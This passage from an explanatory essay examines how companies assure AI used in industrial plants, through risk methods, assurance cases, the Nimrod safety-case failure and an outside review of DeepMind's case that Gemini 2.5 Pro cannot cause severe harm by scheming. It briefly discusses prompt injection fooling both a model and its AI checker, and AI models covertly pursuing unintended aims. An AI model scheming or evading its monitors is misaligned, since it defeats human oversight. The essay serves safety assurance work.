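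The agents also listed many trivial risks beside the serious ones, because they lacked information about the business's priorities. This limits the list's value if an experienced engineer has to spend days removing the trivial ones. The agents worked from tidy summaries of academic papers, whereas a real plant has incomplete drawings and people who disagree. Kakran and colleagues recommend using the agents for drafting and leaving the final judgment to a human architect. In *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs*, Capilla and colleagues (2025) likewise found that Microsoft's Copilot identified more risks and tradeoffs than software students did, but they left a closer study of the accuracy of these results for later.

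Both methods depend heavily on who takes part. The sample assessment names the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment owners as key stakeholders, but not security staff, the AI's supplier or the customers who need the power. Without a security specialist, the participants might never raise the scenario about an attacker on the supplier's server, or might vote for scenarios about repair schedules instead. CISA wants security teams and suppliers involved in the company's wider oversight of AI, so the company could invite the same people to the evaluation.

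No method can list everything a learned component might do. STPA can still help, because it starts with an unsafe command and then looks for causes. The generator AI can only recommend a repair or not, so the analysts can write a safeguard against a missed recommendation, such as keeping the regular inspections, without knowing every reason the AI might miss one. STPA works much less well for an AI agent that can write any command, because the analysts can't go through all the possible commands. Limiting what the AI can do therefore makes the plant safer and the analysis more reliable, and gives the company stronger evidence for an assurance case.

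### Should a language model make safety decisions?

CISA's firmest position is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Its main reasons are that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can make up plausible but false answers. Elsewhere in the guidance, it adds that language models can answer the same question differently each time, that people can't easily see how they reach an answer, and that AI may be too slow for some controls. It expects companies to use language models mostly in business systems, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machines.

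Variation in the model's answers is a weak reason to reject the proposal. Engineers usually build it in deliberately and can reduce it, as Kakran and colleagues did for their agents. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is easier to test, but it is no safer than one whose answers vary.

It is hard to see how language models reach their answers, and CISA says the same of other deep-learning systems, but language models accept a far wider range of inputs. Verifiers can check the ACAS Xu networks, which take only five numbers. A language model that reads maintenance notes has to handle any sentence a contractor might write, including a prompt injection, and engineers have no comparable way to prove what it will do.

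Unreliability is a strong reason against adding AI to the generator, even if models keep improving. Supporting a rate below 1 dangerous error in 10,000 decisions takes 30,000 faultless trials, and real emergencies are too rare to provide that many. Most trials would have to be simulations, and the company would need to repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model.

Ordinary code is better than a language model for emergency shutdowns. If a generator spins too fast, a few lines of code can compare its speed with a limit and shut it down in milliseconds, and an engineer can check every line. A language model would be slower and harder to check, so using one would reduce safety without adding any useful functionality.

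The position is harder to apply to slower decisions, because CISA doesn't define a "safety decision". Suppose a language model summarises the month's forecasts but leaves out a warning about one bearing, and the planner postpones the repair. The planner still made the decision, though largely because of the model's summary. CISA recommends keeping people involved in critical decisions, and the agencies' May 2026 guidance on agents similarly calls for human approval when stakes are high. But a planner who sees only the summary can't correct what it omits, so the planner also needs to see the original warnings.

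A rule based on what the model is allowed to change would be clearer. The company could let a language model request an extra inspection but never cancel, delay or hide one, with ordinary code enforcing the limit. The model might detect that three technicians' notes describe the same odd noise. If it missed this pattern, the plant would be no less safe than before, as long as the company had not reduced its regular inspections. If it raised a false alarm, the company would pay for an unnecessary inspection. The model should not be able to stop the generator by itself, because a hospital might be depending on the power.

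## Assurance cases: writing down why the remaining risk is acceptable

If the generator's owner goes ahead, they will have error rates, a list of hazards and limits on what the AI may do, probably in separate files. An assurance case combines these into one written argument that the AI is safe enough to use, so a reviewer can find the exact step they disagree with.

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, a measurement or some other observation. The argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, establishes a larger claim. A defeater is a recorded doubt that would invalidate one of these steps if correct. A case can also include side claims, which give the assumptions or extra justification an argument needs (*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, 2024).

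### A small case for the generator AI

The top claim might be that the plant can safely use the AI's forecasts at the sensitive threshold while keeping its regular inspections. With the same invented figures as before, four smaller claims could support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misses at most 10% of failures | The supplier's records from other plants, where the AI caught 18 of 20 | This plant's generators are older |
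| The AI cannot change anything in the plant | A test of the one-way data link | The supplier's next version may need a connection back into the plant |
| Staff notice when the data stops arriving | A test in which an engineer disconnects the sensors and the screen shows "no forecast" | A faulty sensor may send old readings with new timestamps |
| The extra false alarms are worth the failures they prevent | Invoices for inspections and repairs, and the crew's inspection log | Inspections may cost more than expected, or the crew may ignore alarms |

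In the claim about false alarms, the company accepts more needless inspections in exchange for fewer missed failures. For a plant with ten generators, the sensitive threshold leads to about 12 needless inspections a year and one missed failure every four years, compared with two or three needless inspections and about one missed failure a year at the middle threshold. By choosing the sensitive threshold, the company spends about $144,000 a year on extra inspections to avoid about $216,000 in extra costs from unexpected failures.

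To write the tradeoff as a claim, the company has to work out what would make the claim false. The sensitive threshold is better than the middle one only if an inspection costs less than $22,500. It also stops being better if the crew ignores more than about 15% of the alarms it produces, assuming the crew would check every alarm at the middle threshold. The company can check the inspection cost and the share of ignored alarms each year.

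The calculation leaves out injuries. An unexpected failure can hurt someone, but so can opening a machine to inspect it, and the sensitive threshold leads to five times as many needless inspections. A reviewer could reasonably record this as another doubt, and the company would need accident records to resolve it. A named manager then has to accept the residual risk, including the missed failure every four years.

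### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Even if all four claims are true, the plant could still be unsafe, because the company may have overlooked some other danger. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes stricter rules to expose such gaps.

They want each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are. The generator case therefore needs a side claim that the four claims cover every important danger, with a hazard analysis as evidence. If a step can't be made deductive, the people writing the case have to acknowledge the gap.

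The evidence must also distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure of this, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(*e* | not *c*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the supplier would get its good result with probability 0.9 if the AI also works on this plant's old generators. If the AI works only on newer machines, the probability might still be 0.6, because the supplier mostly tested newer ones. The weight is then 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. If the supplier had tested old generators, the 0.6 might fall to 0.1, which would raise the weight to 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating such numbers, but they think even a rough judgment of "low" or "high" helps people notice weak evidence.

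People writing a case must also search for defeaters and record what they did about each one. They can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system, or knowingly accept what remains. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also writing a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe, because people building a case tend to favour evidence that supports it.

However, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how strong the evidence has to be. This is another threshold to set, and a company that accepts evidence with a weight of 0.2 may be giving up assurance to launch earlier. The case should record that choice too.

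### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Some engineers try to make the AI itself trustworthy, while others try to make a safe system out of AI they don't trust. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for the second approach from three premises:

- Learned components are black boxes, because nobody knows exactly how they work.
- Testing alone cannot show that a black box is dependable enough for critical work.
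- The surrounding system can provide the missing assurance through outside checks, diversity (differently built components doing the same job) and partitioning (keeping critical parts separate so that faults don't spread to them).

They conclude that assurance should rest on the whole system. How well this works depends on how much of the system is AI, and they describe a range:

| Role of the AI | Example | What can check it |
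|---|---|---|
| Mainly perception, inside a conventional machine | Self-driving car | Ordinary software, or a differently built AI |
| A specific task | Logistics | Checks designed around the known dangers of that task |
| Most of the functionality, with a thin layer of other software | Product built on a language model | Probably more AI, though ordinary software can check some outputs |
| Almost everything | General language model that writes software or handles correspondence | Often unclear, because people can't easily specify a correct result |

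The generator AI belongs in the second row.

### How far testing can go

The black-box premise is true of large models but less true of small ones. For example, verifiers can prove useful properties of the ACAS Xu networks without anyone understanding what each node does. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that, as of the end of 2024, verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the best perception models.

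The argument about testing depends on how rarely critical systems are allowed to fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that catastrophic failures in airliners must happen no more than about once in a billion hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without one. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than 100 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

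Engineers can still certify airliners because they also examine the design. If that examination makes them 95% confident that the software has no faults, *n* hours of testing without a failure support a prediction of another 10*n* hours without one. They can also begin with a small fleet. If it will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, and that year's experience then supports a prediction for the next. But nobody can be 95% confident that a large neural network has no faults, so engineers can't use this method to certify one.

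Testing can be enough when failures don't have to be so rare. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The generator AI only has to catch 90% of failures, a far less demanding target. A company should therefore decide what failure rate it needs before debating whether testing is enough.

### When the checker needs AI too

The case for outside checks is strongest when ordinary code can do the checking. If an unmanned aircraft must stay inside a set area, a conventional navigation system can check its position and take over when necessary. Designers can sometimes change a product to make such a check possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception. The operator gives up flexibility for much stronger assurance.

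In ordinary traffic, a guard without AI may react too crudely. For example, a car's main system might recognise a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency system detects only an obstacle and slams on the brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a middle layer that also uses AI and changes lanes before the emergency system has to act. Nuclear plants have a similar layer, which is meant to keep the plant within safe limits before an emergency shutdown becomes necessary. The design is good because the AI reduces false alarms while ordinary software remains responsible for preventing the worst accidents.

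A language model that answers customers' letters has no such last resort. Ordinary code can block every reply, but it can't tell a misleading one from a good one. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the checker will then probably need AI, and the checker may fail on the same cases as the model.

Suppose the model and the checker each fail once in 10,000 cases. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million cases. If the checker also fails in 1% of the cases where the model fails, they fail together once in a million cases, which is 100 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to confirm that such failures are independent. Some situations are hard for any system. In San Francisco, for example, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving Cruise taxi, which then dragged them several yards. An attacker can also write a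 prompt injection meant to fool both the model and its checker.

An imperfect AI checker can still be worth having. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But such a checker doesn't provide the assurance that a simple, well-understood guard does.

The amount of AI in a system also matters less than whether something simpler can check its output. For example, a language model may write almost all of a machine-checkable proof, but a small conventional program can check every step. For such tasks, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works well even when AI does nearly everything.

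### The case for improving the model

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 paper goes too far in concluding that people should "stop trying to align AI models" and engineer systems that use AI safely. In their longer report, they write that both approaches have merit and that real systems will usually combine them.

A better model improves functionality as well as safety. Suppose a model makes an error in 1 of 100 cases and a checker misses 1 in 100 of those errors. The system then fails once in 10,000 cases. Developers could reduce this to once in a million by making either the model or the checker 100 times better. A better checker would still intervene in about 1 in 100 cases, while the original checker would intervene in only about 1 in 10,000 if the model were better, assuming it catches the same share of the remaining errors. People are less likely to switch off a checker that rarely interrupts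 them.

Training also involves tradeoffs that a guard may be unable to undo. The National Academies explain that learning methods tend to lower the average error rate by allowing more errors in rare cases to get better results in common ones. A perception system may therefore be worst in the unusual situations where its mistakes matter most. The National Academies recommend setting accuracy targets for each scenario, with stricter ones where errors do more harm, and conclude that developers must redesign learned components to maintain verified accuracy in all intended conditions.

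The surrounding system may also depend on the model's confidence estimates. A car can slow down when the model has low confidence about what is ahead, but this works only if predictions made with 99% confidence are correct about 99% of the time. Sometimes the model's developer has no control over the surrounding system, as when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

Improving the model alone often can't reduce errors enough. The National Academies compare an image classifier with 97% accuracy to a common safety target of one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate is about 30 million times higher than the target. The comparison is rough, because the 97% comes from a 2019 paper and a car takes many pictures of each object. But even if the classifier made a thousand times fewer errors, its error rate would still be 30,000 times too high. For the most dangerous uses, assurance has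 to come mainly from the system around the model, though a better model leaves fewer errors for that system to catch.

### The Nimrod safety case

An assurance case can also create false confidence. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, had missed the danger.

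The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), strongly criticised that document. The document took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, 30 years without such an accident would give only about an even chance of another 30 without one, even if nothing changed, but the aircraft were getting older and flying more missions.

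Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturer and that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write it. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. He called the result "paper safety". He found that military safety cases in general gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and were written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe.

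The generator's owner could easily repeat these mistakes by paying the supplier to write the case and never asking the maintenance crew which alarms they ignore. AI also makes it easier to produce an impressive document. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that when AI writes the documents and there is pressure to move quickly, a finished case no longer shows that anyone understands the system.

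Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short and having the organisation that bears the risk write them with its front-line staff. But there is little evidence that they work. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found a lack of evidence that they are effective as a tool for regulators. The Nimrod accident shows how badly a careless safety case can fail, but we can't tell from one accident whether well-prepared ones make accidents less likely.

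### Outside review and accepted doubts

Independent review should help, but reviewers also have to try to prove the case wrong. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reviews a case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. In DeepMind's view, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that it did not have both.

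Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it themselves, for example as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. They then challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth, citing a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment. Their other main example, the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of about $460 million in 2012, is weaker because it was less than half their $1 billion threshold.

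The reviewers also found that DeepMind had listed several doubts about its argument and apparently accepted them without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable. A reader can't tell whether DeepMind accepted a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in a million chance of severe harm. This may matter less if the case was only a research exercise, and the reviewers could not determine whether Google had used it to decide on the model's release. Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode show an accepted tradeoff much more clearly, though they are not an assurance case.

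The review is good evidence that a small outside team can find serious gaps in a published case. It is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0 itself, because Bloomfield helped invent the method and took part in the review, and nobody reviewed the same case with another method. The review took about four person-months, which a company in a hurry to launch may be unwilling to spend.

An assurance case also has to change when the system or its surroundings do. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements that warn when part of the argument is failing. For example, a self-driving car might be required to stay at least one metre from pedestrians, and engineers could investigate frequent violations before the car hits anyone. At the generator plant, the indicator could be the share of alarms the crew ignores. If it rises above 15%, the company has to reconsider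 its alarm threshold.

Barrett and colleagues propose a statement showing that the person signing the case understands it well enough to explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, an assessor might ask the plant manager which threshold would be best if inspections became much more expensive. The researchers have devised such questions but have not yet tested whether they work. The statement is also one more document, so it could become paperwork too.

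### What the standards require and what is missing

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case in which evidence and reasoning support every claim. It also sets extensive requirements for safety performance indicators. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and also calls for an assurance argument.

The University of York's AMLAS method helps engineers build the assurance case for a learned component while they develop it. It covers the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The data work is especially useful for exposing tradeoffs, because engineers have to justify what they put in the training set and what they left out. But none of the three documents sets how many false alarms are acceptable for each missed danger, so the company still has to choose that number and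 defend it.

The evidence for such a choice is often missing. The National Academies found that researchers mostly evaluate models in isolation, usually for accuracy alone, and that there is little guidance on evaluating whole systems in use. They also found a gap in both the science and the practice of understanding tradeoffs between qualities such as robustness, security and speed. They want an independent body to analyse incidents and near misses, and want manufacturers to be required to upgrade systems already in use to remove the causes of those events.

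To show that the tradeoff is acceptable for the generator, the plant needs to know how many failures the AI detects in old recordings and how many alarms the crew will act on. The AI's supplier can measure the first figure, but only the plant can find out the second.
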